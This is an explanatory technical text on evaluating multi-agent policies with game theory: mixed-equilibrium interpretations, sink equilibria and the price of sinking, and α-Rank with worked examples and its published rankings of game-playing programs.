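A mixed equilibrium can describe a population in which nobody randomises. Suppose 40 percent of inspectors always audit and 25 percent of taxpayers always cheat. A randomly matched pair then behaves like the mixed equilibrium. Nash himself proposed this interpretation, and it suits policies in wide use, where different users run different programs. It works best for large populations. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) shows that some mixed equilibria have no such counterpart in a finite population.

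Harsanyi offered a different interpretation in 1973, known as purification. He added a small private element to each player's payoffs, so that each player has a definite best choice but the others can't predict it. In the inspection game, suppose that auditing has an extra cost that only the inspector knows, and cheating has an extra benefit that only the taxpayer knows. Each is equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. In equilibrium, the inspector audits if the extra cost is below −0.018, and the taxpayer cheats if the extra benefit is above 0.051. Neither player randomises, and each strictly prefers their choice except exactly at these thresholds. An observer who can't see the private amounts finds that the inspector audits 41.0 percent of the time and the taxpayer cheats 24.6 percent of the time. As the range shrinks towards zero, these rates approach the 40 and 25 percent of the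 mixed equilibrium.

Purification answers the complaint that players have no incentive to mix in the right proportions, but it needs strong conditions, as Morris explains in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008). In Harsanyi's result, the private changes to the players' payoffs must be independent of one another and vary continuously. Weaker conditions can guarantee that the altered game has a pure equilibrium, but its pure equilibria may not approximate every mixed equilibrium of the original game.

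Private information that doesn't affect anyone's payoffs can also replace a coin toss. Greinecker and Podczeck use Robert Aumann's idea of a secret roulette wheel, in which a player observes a random event that nobody else can see and follows a fixed rule for what to do after each result. Osborne and Rubinstein find it hard to accept that people base deliberate choices on irrelevant facts, such as what a manager had for breakfast. This criticism is weaker for software, because a program that draws its moves from a random seed applies a fixed rule to that seed, and its designer put the seed there on purpose.

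In another interpretation, each player makes a definite choice, and the probabilities describe what the other players believe about it. Osborne and Rubinstein object that this predicts very little. The inspector may audit or trust, the taxpayer may cheat or comply, and all four combinations are consistent with the equilibrium beliefs, so an evaluator can't use those beliefs to decide which policy to deploy.

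### When there is no pure equilibrium

An evaluator who accepts only pure equilibria can't certify any profile in a game that has none. The payoff table still shows that Zen usually beats the value-network version, but every pair of programs fails the equilibrium test. The test also doesn't measure how much players gain by switching. The routing network of Goemans and colleagues fails it even though no switch saves much more than 2 percent. Rock-paper-scissors also fails, and there a switch can turn a certain loss into a certain win.

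The evaluator then has to change either the game or the standard. Leaving out Zen would create a pure equilibrium but would ignore a real rival. Adding a policy can also create one. Suppose a new Go program starts each game by drawing one of the three existing programs with probabilities 5/8, 1/8 and 1/4. If both players choose the new program, neither can gain by switching, so this is a pure equilibrium of the larger meta-game. The new program is the same mixture as before, listed as a single policy. Requiring pure profiles therefore excludes randomness only if the policies must be deterministic, as they must in the model of Yan and colleagues.

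Yan and colleagues keep the game and the deterministic policies, but evaluate the policies by sink equilibria instead of Nash equilibria. Sink equilibria consist of pure profiles and exist in every finite game.

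## What is a sink equilibrium, and how can it score policies?

A sink equilibrium is a set of pure profiles in which players can get from any profile to any other by switching to best responses, but can't leave the set that way. In the inspection game, the four profiles together form one. Goemans and colleagues introduced the idea to describe where players end up if they keep making best responses, whether or not the game has a pure equilibrium. Yan and colleagues turned it into a score for policies.

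### Why every finite game has one

One profile is reachable from another if you can get to it by following arrows in the best-response graph. A strongly connected component is a set of profiles that are all reachable from one another, where adding any other profile would make this untrue. Every profile belongs to exactly one component, and may be the only profile in it. A sink equilibrium is a component with no arrow leading out of it.

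To prove that a sink equilibrium exists, let *R*(*s*) be the set of profiles reachable from *s*, including *s* itself. The game has finitely many profiles, so we can pick an *s* for which *R*(*s*) is as small as possible. If *t* is in *R*(*s*), then everything reachable from *t* is also reachable from *s*, so *R*(*t*) lies inside *R*(*s*). *R*(*t*) can't be smaller than *R*(*s*), so the two sets are equal, and *s* is reachable from *t*. Every profile in *R*(*s*) can therefore be reached from every other, by going through *s*. No arrow leads out of *R*(*s*), because it contains everything reachable from *s*. So *R*(*s*) is a sink equilibrium.

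The proof that sink equilibria always exist uses no fixed-point theorem. Biggar and Shames (2025) point out in *Preference graphs* that sink equilibria always exist because the solution may be a set of profiles, whereas Nash equilibria always exist because players may randomise.

A pure equilibrium has no outgoing arrow, so it is a sink by itself. A sink with only one profile has no outgoing arrow, so it is a pure equilibrium. A larger sink contains no pure equilibria, because each of its profiles has an arrow to another profile.

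The inspection game with settlement offers has two sinks: the original cycle of four profiles, and the profile where both sides offer. The other four profiles, in which only one side offers, belong to neither sink. From each of them, the players enter the cycle if the side that offered switches first, and settle if the other side switches first.

If a randomly chosen player makes a best response at each step, the players eventually reach a sink with probability 1, because from every profile some sequence of switches leads to a sink and has a positive chance of happening next. Suppose that in the settlement game all nine starting profiles are equally likely, and each of the two players is equally likely to be chosen at each step. The players then settle with probability 1/9 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 1/3 and cycle forever with probability 2/3. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024)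 proposes describing a game by probabilities of this kind, although in its model players are more likely to make switches that gain more. It also gives a fast method for computing the probabilities from a payoff table.

*Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* (2026) simulated 77,364 problems in which agents shared resources and some might be unable to observe others. About 5.85 percent of the problems had a sink with several profiles. These sinks arose when the links showing who could observe whom formed a loop, and they disappeared when losing more links broke the loop.

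Definitions of a sink equilibrium differ in how they treat ties. Suppose two people can each join a project that pays both of them 1 if both join, and nothing otherwise. If neither joins, neither can gain by joining alone, so this is a pure equilibrium. Yan and colleagues draw an arrow only if a switch makes the player strictly better off, so under their definition this profile is a sink. Biggar and Shames also draw arrows in both directions between profiles when the player switching is indifferent. One person may then join despite gaining nothing, which gives the other a reason to join, so the only sink is the profile where both join. With arrows for ties, a pure equilibrium is sure to be a sink of one profile only if it is strict, meaning that every player would lose by switching.

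### The price of sinking

The price of anarchy compares the best outcome a group could achieve with its worst Nash equilibrium. If the group's best total payoff is 10 and its worst equilibrium gives 5, the price of anarchy is 2. For costs, the ratio is inverted, so 1 is always the best possible value. Goemans and colleagues defined the price of sinking the same way, but with the worst sink equilibrium instead of the worst Nash equilibrium.

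A sink may contain profiles with different social values, so the sink's value is the long-run average social value of the profiles visited during random best-response play. At each step, a player chosen at random makes a best response, or stays put if already playing one.

Their routing network has one sink, the cycle of four profiles described earlier. Exactly one player wants to switch in each profile, so the players spend a quarter of the time at each. Multiplying each player's delay by their traffic and adding the two gives totals of 167, 196, 196 and 169 around the cycle, with an average of 182. The lowest total in any of the game's sixteen profiles is 167. The price of sinking is therefore 182/167, or about 1.09, so the endless switching keeps the average total only about 9% above the lowest possible.

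Goemans and colleagues also proved a bound on the price of sinking for all weighted congestion games whose delays are polynomials of degree at most *d* with no negative coefficients. It is at most a constant times 2^(2*d*) × *d*^(2*d*+3). The bound doesn't depend on the number of players or the size of the network, but it is very loose for an example like theirs. For *d* = 2, the expression is 2,048 before multiplying by the constant.

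The proof bounds how much one player's switch can harm the others. When a player joins a resource, the total delay of the players already there rises by at most *d* times the newcomer's own delay on it. So a player who can greatly reduce their own delay by switching also reduces the total delay. If the total is far above the optimum, enough players can do this that a random best response lowers it on average. Otherwise, a single best response can't raise it by much.

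The same argument shows that players can reach good outcomes long before they reach an equilibrium. With linear delays, players may need exponentially many best responses to reach a pure equilibrium. Goemans and colleagues showed that far fewer random best responses bring the expected total delay within a constant factor of the optimum. For comparison, the University of Washington's *Algorithms and Economics of Networks* (2007) reports that the total delay at the worst equilibrium with linear delays can be 2.618 times the optimum.

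Bounds on the price of anarchy don't automatically apply to sinks. Many of these bounds rely on an inequality called smoothness, which limits how far the players' choices can take them from the optimum. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (2024) constructs smooth games in which the only sink is worthless compared with the optimum, even though smoothness limits how bad their Nash equilibria can be. The paper obtains useful guarantees for sinks only by assuming more about the game.

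### When sinks and Nash equilibria disagree

The game of responsible and irresponsible agents, introduced earlier as an argument for pure profiles, shows how large the disagreement can be. Suppose 100 agents each have 100 irresponsible options. Each responsible agent gets 1, one irresponsible agent wins a prize of 2, and the other irresponsible agents get nothing. One way to pick the winner is to add up the numbers of the chosen options, divide by the number of irresponsible agents, and use the remainder.

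The social value, which is the sum of the payoffs, is highest when exactly one agent is irresponsible, at 99 + 2 = 101. But if each agent makes one best response in turn, all 100 become irresponsible, and the social value falls to 2. They keep changing options to take the prize from one another, but they never become responsible again. The profiles in which everyone is irresponsible form the only sink, so the price of sinking is 101/2 = 50.5.

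In a Nash equilibrium, every agent must get at least 1 on average, because acting responsibly guarantees that much. The social value is therefore at least 100, and the price of anarchy is at most 1.01. In one mixed equilibrium, each agent is irresponsible with a probability of about 1.6 percent and picks an option at random.

With *n* agents, the price of sinking is (*n* + 1)/2 and the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/*n*. If the prize is slightly more than 1, the price of sinking is almost *n*, and the price of anarchy stays close to 1.

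This is almost the largest price of sinking possible in a valid-utility game, a class that includes some models of auctions and of firms choosing locations. Such a game meets three conditions:

- The social value never falls when an agent contributes more, and each contribution adds less the more there is already.
- An agent's payoff is at least what the group would lose if that agent did nothing.
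- The payoffs add up to no more than the social value.

Goemans and colleagues proved that the price of sinking in a valid-utility game is at most *n* + 1. Let OPT be the highest social value and *V* the current one. The first two conditions imply that the payoffs the agents would each get by making a best response alone add up to at least OPT − *V*. The third condition implies that the social value after an agent's best response is at least that agent's payoff. If a random agent moves, the social value afterwards is therefore at least (OPT − *V*)/*n* on average. In the long run, the average social value *v* is the same before and after a move, so *v* ≥ (OPT − *v*)/*n*, which gives *v* ≥ OPT/(*n* + 1).

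Sinks can be much better than Nash equilibria. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes an earlier result about a family of three-player games. In one example, the players sit in a circle and each shows heads or tails. A player who matches their left neighbour gets nothing, and otherwise gets 1 for showing heads or 9 for showing tails. If all three show the same side, everyone wants to switch. In each of the other six profiles, exactly one player matches their left neighbour and wants to switch, and best responses cycle through all six.

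In each of these six profiles, one player gets 9, one gets 1 and one gets 0, for a total of 10. In the mixed equilibrium, each player shows tails nine times in ten and gets 0.9 on average, so the total is 2.7. Replacing the 9 with a larger number raises the total in the sink without limit, while the total in the mixed equilibrium stays below 3.

The price of sinking therefore can't safely replace the price of anarchy, or vice versa. The price of sinking is relevant when players move one at a time and can see what the others are doing.

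### Two metrics for policies

Yan and colleagues score each pure profile in a meta-game by the sink it belongs to. They define a profile's performance as a weighted average of the agents' payoffs. An evaluator who cares equally about all agents weights them equally, or can put all the weight on one agent if only that agent matters. The profile then gets one of two scores.

The **cycle-based metric** is computed by averaging the performance of the profiles in each cycle of best responses in the sink, then taking the lowest average. If the sink is a pure equilibrium, the score is that profile's performance.

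The **memory-based metric** is for a system that can store only *m* profiles. It is the lowest average of any sequence of *m* profiles in the sink in which each profile follows from the previous one by a best response.

Both metrics score a profile 0 if it is outside every sink, so payoffs can't be negative. Otherwise, such a profile could outrank one in a sink.

The three-resource example has costs of up to 11, so let each player's payoff be 12 minus their cost. With weights 1 and 2 on the resources, and equal weights on the two players' payoffs, the profiles score as follows, in the order in which best responses visit them:

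| Profile | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ({*a*}, {*b*}) | 11 | 4 | 7.5 |
| ({*a*}, {*a*, *c*}) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| ({*b*, *c*}, {*a*, *c*}) | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| ({*b*, *c*}, {*b*}) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only cycle passes through all four profiles, so the cycle-based metric is (7.5 + 5 + 4 + 3)/4 = 4.875. If *m* = 2, the possible pairs of consecutive profiles average 6.25, 4.5, 3.5 and 5.25, so the memory-based metric is the lowest of these, 3.5.

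The memory-based metric does not rise steadily with *m*. It is 3 for *m* = 1, 4 for *m* = 3 and 4.875 for *m* = 4, then falls to 4.5 for *m* = 5 because the worst sequence of five profiles includes the worst profile twice. It approaches 4.875 as *m* grows. In general, the two metrics differ by at most *L* × *J*/*m*, where *L* is the number of profiles in the longest cycle and *J* is the highest possible payoff.

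Yan and colleagues use the worst case because random best responses may follow any path in the sink, so the metric is a lower bound on performance. In this example, the long-run average that Goemans and colleagues use is also 4.875, because the sink has only one cycle. If a sink has several cycles, the two scores can differ widely, because the worst cycle determines the worst-case score even if players almost never follow it.

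### Searching for the best sink

If a game has several sinks, agents who only make best responses stay in whichever one they reach first. Yan and colleagues designed a training method, called perturbed strict best response dynamics, that can escape from a poor sink. It keeps the last *m* profiles and their payoffs in memory. Each round has three steps:

1. The system computes *x*, the average performance of the profiles in memory, and sets an exploration rate of ε^*f*(*x*). Here ε is a number between 0 and 1, and *f* is a function that grows quickly with *x*. The better the profiles in memory, the lower the exploration rate.
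2. The system picks one agent at random. That agent uses reinforcement learning to find a best response while the others keep their policies. However, each agent has a chance equal to the exploration rate of drawing a random policy instead.
3. If the selected agent has gained, the new profile replaces the oldest one in memory. If the latest profile in memory is a pure equilibrium, the system stores another copy of it. Otherwise the memory stays the same. With a probability equal to the exploration rate, the system ignores these rules and stores the new profile anyway.

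Without exploration, the memory would eventually contain only profiles from one sink. Exploration sometimes moves the system to another sink, but less often when the profiles in memory are good, so the system spends more of its time in good sinks.

Adding 4 to every payoff in the settlement game ensures that none is negative. The sink where both sides offer then scores 5, and the cycle scores 3.625. With *f*(*x*) = 4^*x* and ε = 0.99, the exploration rate is about 22 percent when the memory is full of profiles from the cycle, but about 1 in 30,000 when it is full of settlements.

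Yan and colleagues prove that as ε approaches 0, the profiles that remain in memory with positive probability are exactly those in the sink with the highest cycle-based metric. The theorem requires that:

- only one sink has the highest score, and the evaluator knows a number δ₀ such that it beats every other sink by at least δ₀;
- payoffs lie between 0 and a known maximum *J*;
- the selected agent always finds an exact best response, unless it is exploring;
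- *f*(*x*) grows by a factor of more than *vn* − *n* + 1 whenever *x* rises by some δ smaller than δ₀, where *v* is the number of sinks and *n* the number of agents;
- the memory holds at least 2*LJ*/(δ₀ − δ) profiles.

The condition on *f* is needed because leaving a sink may take one exploratory choice or several at once. A sink's performance therefore only roughly determines how hard it is to leave, and *f* must grow fast enough to outweigh the difference.

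For the memory-based metric, the theorem needs no minimum memory and no bound on payoffs. If the evaluator doesn't know δ₀, a similar theorem guarantees a sink whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the best.

These conditions are hard to meet. In the settlement game, with δ = 1, the memory must hold 2 × 4 × 6/0.375 = 128 profiles, although the game has only nine. The evaluator also needs to know the number of sinks and the length of the longest cycle. Finding these normally requires mapping the whole best-response graph, and with that map one could pick out the best sink directly. Upper bounds on the two numbers are enough, but loose bounds require a longer memory and a more extreme *f*.

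Exact best responses are also a strong assumption. In the routing network of Goemans and colleagues, a learner that failed to notice savings of 2 percent would stop at a profile that isn't an equilibrium.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long the search takes. With a smaller ε, the search leaves both good and bad sinks less often. Lowering ε from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the exploration rate in the settlement game's cycle from 22 percent to about 1 in 2,500. Every round may involve training an agent from start to finish. Yan and colleagues report no experiments and leave practical applications to future work.

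### How hard it is to find a sink

Given the full payoff table, Hakim and colleagues find all the sinks in time roughly proportional to the table's size. Their graph has an arrow for every switch of strategy that doesn't make the switching player worse off. To reduce the number of arrows, they sort each player's strategies by payoff for each combination of the others' strategies, and keep only the arrows between neighbours in that order. This leaves at most two arrows per player from each profile and doesn't change the sinks.

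The table itself may be hard to obtain, because confirming a sink requires taking the measurements described earlier for a pure equilibrium, but at every profile in the sink. There may be a great many profiles. If the game of responsible and irresponsible agents has ten agents with ten irresponsible options each, its sink contains ten billion.

Games with a short description and a huge number of profiles are harder still. *The complexity of game dynamics* (Fabrikant and Papadimitriou, 2008) studies graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours, and a model of how the networks that make up the internet choose routes. For both, deciding whether a given profile belongs to a sink is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but unlimited time. Computer scientists believe that such problems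 are harder than NP-complete ones.

*On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink Equilibria* (Mirrokni and Skopalik, 2009) proved the same for weighted congestion games and valid-utility games. It also showed that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether such a game has any sink other than its pure equilibria. A computer can quickly check a proposed pure equilibrium but not a proposed sink, because the path back to a profile may be exponentially long.

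The proof builds a weighted congestion game that imitates a computer with limited memory. One player's strategy records the computer's internal state, another's records its position in memory, and each memory cell has a player whose strategy records its contents. A "transition" player moves through strategies for reading, writing and checking, and each move gives the relevant players a reason to switch. After one round of switches, the profile describes the computer's next step. If the program stops, the players reach a pure equilibrium, but if it runs forever, it keeps returning to its starting point, so the starting profile is in a sink. Deciding whether that profile is in a sink is therefore as hard as deciding whether the program stops.

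Mirrokni and Skopalik point out that this also makes it hard to estimate the probability that players are at a given profile after many best responses, because even a rough estimate would require knowing whether that probability is zero.

### What the metrics can't distinguish

Every profile in a sink gets the same score. In the three-resource example, ({*a*}, {*b*}) has a performance of 7.5 and ({*b*, *c*}, {*b*}) has a performance of 3, but both score 4.875. The score measures how well the players do while they cycle, but it doesn't show which profile would be best if they could agree to stay there.

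Scores can also change abruptly. If the delay on *b* at load 2 fell from 8 to 6.9, player 2 would no longer want to leave ({*a*}, {*b*}). That profile would become the only sink, with a score of 8.05, and the scores of the other three would fall from 4.875 to 0. A small error in measuring one payoff can have the same effect.

The metrics are least informative for two-player games in which one player wins and the other loses. Each of the three Go programs compared earlier, for example, usually loses to one of the others. If two players each choose one of these programs, best responses cycle through the six profiles in which they choose different ones. The players' win rates always add up to 1, so with equal weights every profile has a performance of 0.5, and so does the sink. Giving all the weight to one player gives the sink the same score, because that player's average win rate around the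 cycle is also 0.5.

The metrics can still rule out weak programs. A fourth program that lost to all three would never be a best response, so every profile containing it would score 0.

Sink scores can also overlook a strong program. Suppose a new program wins 55 percent of its games against each of the three programs in the cycle. Both players choosing it is a pure equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching. But players in the cycle never switch to it, because each old program has an old rival that beats it more than 55 percent of the time. The game now has two sinks, and both score 0.5, so the metric ranks the new program no higher than the cycle even though it beats every rival. The training method of Yan and colleagues has no guarantee here either, because no single sink has the highest score.

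This happens because the graph includes only best responses. If players may make any switch that improves their payoff, the losing player in each of the six profiles can switch to the new program, and the other player then gains by doing the same. The cycle is then no longer a sink, and the only sink is the profile where both players choose the new program. Biggar and Shames report that zero-sum games without ties always have a single sink if the graph includes every improving switch, but can have several if it includes only best responses. Partly for this reason, they consider the larger graph the better model. Yan and colleagues chose best responses because a reinforcement learner aims for the best policy against fixed opponents, not just a better one.

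## How does α-Rank rank policies when there is no stable profile?

α-Rank scores each pure profile by the share of time that an evolutionary process spends there. Omidshafiei and colleagues designed the process so that profitable switches usually succeed and losing ones usually fail. Because it never has to settle, it produces a ranking even in a game with no pure equilibrium.

### The algorithm

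α-Rank replaces each player with a population of *m* individuals. Everyone in a population starts with the same policy, so the populations together make up one pure profile. Now and then an individual mutates, which means that it adopts a different policy at random. Mutations are so rare that each new policy either dies out or takes over its population before another mutant appears anywhere. The other populations stay fixed in the meantime, so only two payoffs from the table matter: what the mutant policy earns against the other populations, and what the old policy earns.

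Policies spread by imitation. At each step, the process picks two individuals from the mutant's population, and the first may copy the second. If the first earns *f*₁ and the second earns *f*₂, the first copies with probability

1 / (1 + e^(α(*f*₁ − *f*₂))).

If α is zero, an individual is equally likely to copy the other policy or keep its own, whichever is better. If α is large, individuals nearly always copy a better policy and almost never copy a worse one.

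Let Δ be the mutant's payoff minus the old policy's. However many mutants there are, their number is e^(−αΔ) times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one. The chance that a single mutant takes over the population is therefore 1 divided by the sum 1 + e^(−αΔ) + e^(−2αΔ) + … + e^(−(*m*−1)αΔ). This is a geometric series, which gives

ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−*m*αΔ)),

or 1/*m* if the two policies earn the same. With 50 individuals and α = 1, a mutant that earns 1 more than the old policy takes over 63 percent of the time. One that earns the same takes over 2 percent of the time, and one that earns 1 less takes over about three times in 10²².

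These chances define a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its states are the pure profiles. At each step the chain picks one of the possible single-player switches, all equally likely, and makes it with probability ρ or otherwise stays put. Every switch has some chance of succeeding, so the chain can get from any profile to any other and has exactly one stationary distribution. This distribution gives the share of time the chain spends at each profile in the long run, which is that profile's α-Rank score.

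If two players choose from the same list of policies, as in the Go meta-game, α-Rank needs only one population. A mutant then plays against the individuals it could replace, and α-Rank scores individual policies rather than profiles.

### The three-resource example

The table gives the α-Rank scores, for populations of 50, in the version of the three-resource example where the players have weights 1 and 2. Each payoff is a cost with its sign reversed.

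| Profile | Gain to the player who wants to leave | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | Large α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ({*a*}, {*b*}) | 1 | 45% | 32% | 25% |
| ({*a*}, {*a*, *c*}) | 2 | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| ({*b*, *c*}, {*a*, *c*}) | 2 | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| ({*b*, *c*}, {*b*}) | 8 | 8% | 20% | 25% |

At moderate α, the process stays longest at ({*a*}, {*b*}), because player 2 gains only 1 by leaving and a mutant with such a small advantage often dies out. At large α, any profitable mutant takes over, however small its advantage. Each profile has exactly one profitable switch, which comes up half the time, so the process spends an average of two steps at each profile before moving on. All four profiles therefore get a score of 1/4.

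By contrast, a strict pure equilibrium scores 100 percent at large α if players can reach it from every profile by profitable switches. If the delay on *b* at load 2 falls from 8 to 6.9, as in the earlier example, ({*a*}, {*b*}) becomes such an equilibrium. No mutant can take over there at large α, and the process always returns to it from the other three profiles.

Omidshafiei and colleagues found the same effect of α in a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. Paper scores highest at intermediate α, but all three strategies score 1/3 when α is large. In the mixed equilibrium, a player chooses rock 1/16 of the time, paper 5/8 and scissors 5/16. They say the scores differ from the equilibrium because α-Rank describes which strategies survive, while an equilibrium prescribes how to play. A player who followed the scores and chose each strategy a third of the time could be exploited.

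Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling α, so whether a value of α is large depends on the size of the payoffs. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting with a small α and raising it exponentially until the ranking stops changing. Watching the scores is safer than watching the order, because the order doesn't show how close the scores are. In the example above, ({*a*}, {*b*}) is still narrowly first at α = 10, although all four scores round to 25.0 percent.

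### Markov-Conley chains

As α grows, the chance that a new policy takes over approaches 1 if it is better than the current one, 1/*m* if it is equally good and 0 if it is worse. The process then follows a graph with an arrow for every switch that doesn't make the switching player worse off. Eventually the process enters a sink of this graph and never leaves. Omidshafiei and colleagues call the random walk inside such a sink a Markov-Conley chain. In this walk, all strictly profitable switches are equally likely, and switches between equally good policies are less likely. A strict pure equilibrium is a Markov-Conley chain with one profile.

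Conley proved that any dynamical system can be divided into parts it keeps returning to and points that lead to those parts. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied this to the replicator dynamic, a standard model of evolution in which a policy's share of an infinite population grows if it earns more than average. They proved that every set of a certain kind where this dynamic can settle contains at least one Markov-Conley chain. Later researchers conjectured that such sets and these chains correspond one to one, but *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) gave counterexamples.

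If a game has several sinks, the process with infinite α stays in whichever one it enters first, so there is no single ranking. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) describes the two usual remedies, which are to keep α large but finite or to change the infinite-α process slightly so that it can leave a sink. In either case, rare mistakes move the process between sinks, and the scores depend on which mistakes are most likely.

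For example, the inspection game with settlement offers has two sinks, the cycle and the settlement. The process leaves the settlement if one side stops offering and loses 1, which can happen in four ways. The smallest loss that leads out of the cycle is also 1, but only one mistake has it, when a taxpayer caught cheating offers to settle and the inspector doesn't, so the taxpayer gets −4 instead of −3. After any of these mistakes, two of the three profitable switches lead to the cycle and one leads to the settlement. As α grows, the settlement's score approaches 1/33, or about 3 percent, and the cycle's approaches 97 percent, even though both players earn more by settling than they do on average in the cycle.

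If α is infinite and every losing switch has the same tiny chance of succeeding, however large the loss, the settlement and the four profiles in the cycle score 20 percent each. The scores can also depend on the units of the payoffs. Doubling all the taxpayer's payoffs doesn't change anyone's preferences, but the player who switches out of the cycle now loses at least 2, while the inspector still loses only 1 by abandoning the settlement. As a result, the settlement's score falls to zero at large finite α.

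Omidshafiei and colleagues see an advantage over Nash equilibrium in the fact that α-Rank always gives a unique answer. But in a game with several sinks, that answer comes from assumptions about mistakes, which an evaluator may have no reason to make. Yan and colleagues' cycle-based metric compares what the players earn, so it ranks the settlement above the cycle.

### The rankings published in 2019

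The 2019 paper applied α-Rank to programs for Go, chess, simulated soccer and poker. The scores below are shares of time at large α.

| Meta-game | What α-Rank scored | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 7 versions of AlphaGo | 1.0 |
| Chess | 56 snapshots of AlphaZero | 0.39, 0.22, 0.19, 0.14, 0.05 |
| Soccer | 10 agents | 0.42, 0.17, 0.16, 0.14, 0.07, 0.04 |
| Kuhn poker, 3 players | 64 profiles | 0.22, 0.14, 0.12 |
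| Kuhn poker, 4 players | 256 profiles | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07 |
| Leduc poker, 2 players | 9 profiles | 1.0 |

The AlphaGo result is the simplest. The full version, which combines a value network, a policy network and simulated games, got the whole score, and the seven versions formed no cycles among themselves. The table did not include Zen, which earlier formed a cycle with two of these versions.

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and the 56 snapshots come from different stages of its training. Their order in training provides an independent check on the ranking, because later snapshots should usually be stronger. The last snapshot ranked first with a score of 0.39, and most of the other leaders were also from near the end. But the snapshot taken 86.4 percent of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of those taken at 88.8, 90.3 and 93.3 percent.

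The soccer agents played two against two in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and their results contained many cycles. α-Rank's top three were the agents that the data's creators had singled out as strongest. Three others had positive scores, and the remaining four scored zero.

In Kuhn poker, a very small form of poker, each player had four policies, numbered from 0, which plays at random, to 3, the latest produced by training. With three players, the profile in which everyone used policy 3 ranked second, behind one in which the first player used policy 2. With four players, that same profile, with everyone using policy 3, ranked fifth. In Leduc poker, which is somewhat larger, α-Rank gave one profile the entire score, which agrees with the earlier analysis by Tuyls and colleagues.

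These results show that a single method can handle cycles, more than two players and games that are not zero-sum. They are weaker evidence that the rankings are right, because there was little to check the rankings against apart from the order of training, and the paper treated every measured payoff as exact.

### The number of profiles

Omidshafiei and colleagues show that a computer can find the scores in time proportional to the cube of the number of profiles. This is easier than finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game. Most entries in the chain's transition matrix are zero, since only one player can switch policies at a time. With six players and four policies each, there are 4,096 profiles, and 99.5 percent of the matrix's entries are zero.

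α-Rank requires an evaluator to measure every profile before calculating the scores, and the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of players. Pieroth and Bichler (2022), in *α-Rank-Collections*, conclude that the method suits only games of moderate size. They point to later work by Yang and colleagues that estimates the scores without building the full table of profiles.

### Errors in the payoffs

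At large α, the scores depend on the direction of each arrow, and a small error can reverse an arrow between two nearly equal payoffs. Suppose the true delay on *b* at load 2 in the three-resource example is 7.1. Player 2 then gains 0.1 by leaving ({*a*}, {*b*}), and all four profiles score 25 percent. If an evaluator measures the delay as 6.9, ({*a*}, {*b*}) scores 100 percent. With α = 0.1, the same error raises its score only from 77 to 85 percent. A smaller α makes the scores less sensitive to such errors, but more dependent on the units of each player's payoffs.

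Rowland and colleagues worked out how many games are enough to get every arrow right. Suppose there are *K* players and *S* profiles, payoffs lie between −*M* and *M*, and any switch changes the switching player's payoff by at least Δ. Every arrow is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of games played at each profile is more than

8*M*² × ln(2*SK*/δ) / Δ².

For example, two players might choose from ten programs and score 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If every switch changes the win rate by at least five percentage points, about 7,200 games per profile are enough for 95 percent confidence. If the smallest change is one point, the number rises to about 180,000.

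These are worst-case guarantees. In simulations based on the soccer and poker tables, Rowland and colleagues needed about 1,000 games per profile for reasonably accurate scores at finite α. They also designed a method, ResponseGraphUCB, that plays games where the direction of an arrow is still uncertain. It keeps a confidence interval for each payoff and stops comparing two profiles when their intervals no longer overlap. The soccer game has 900 such comparisons, and the stricter versions of the method reached their limit of 100,000 games without settling them all. If two payoffs are exactly equal, no method of this kind is guaranteed to stop.

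An evaluator who can't remove the errors can still report them. Rowland and colleagues give an efficient way to compute a range for each α-Rank score from a range for each payoff. Reporting these ranges keeps a profile from looking like a clear winner when its score could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

Pieroth and Bichler consider a different kind of uncertainty, about how much the players value each outcome. In their example, two players compete for a prize, and each can fight or yield. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize or being hurt. If the prize is worth 4 and being hurt is worth −2, fighting is always better, and at large α the profile where both fight scores 100 percent. If the prize is worth 2 and being hurt is worth −4, each player wants to do the opposite of the other, and the two profiles where exactly one fights score 50 percent each. In both cases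 the players prefer winning to getting nothing, and getting nothing to being hurt, so knowing this order isn't enough to determine the ranking.

One solution is to compute α-Rank for every plausible set of payoffs and average the scores, weighted by probability. If each player is equally likely to have either set of values, independently of the other, the profile where both fight gets an average score of 25 percent, and the two profiles where only one fights get 37.5 percent each.

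### Copies of a policy

The scores also depend on which policies the evaluator includes. The three Go programs that form a cycle score 1/3 each at large α. If the evaluator adds an exact copy of the value-network version of AlphaGo, Zen ranks first alone. Zen beats both copies, so its score rises to 40 percent. The policy-network version now loses to two programs instead of one, so mutants replace it twice as often, and its score falls to 20 percent. The two copies also score 20 percent each.

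Omidshafiei and colleagues criticise Elo ratings because adding copies of a weak program can inflate another program's rating. α-Rank avoids this problem if the game has a single sink and the weak program is outside it, but copies of a program inside the sink distort the scores. Near-copies are common, since evaluators often include several snapshots from the same training run.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, argue that a rating should stay the same when someone adds a copy of an existing entry. Otherwise evaluators have to remove duplicates by hand, and anyone who can submit entries can manipulate the result. They say earlier methods with this property work only for two-player zero-sum games, and they propose one for general games, based on coarse correlated equilibrium.

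### Better responses or best responses

α-Rank allows any switch that doesn't make a player worse off, while Yan and colleagues allow only strict best responses. In the three-resource example this makes no difference, because each player has only two strategies and a better response is always the best one.

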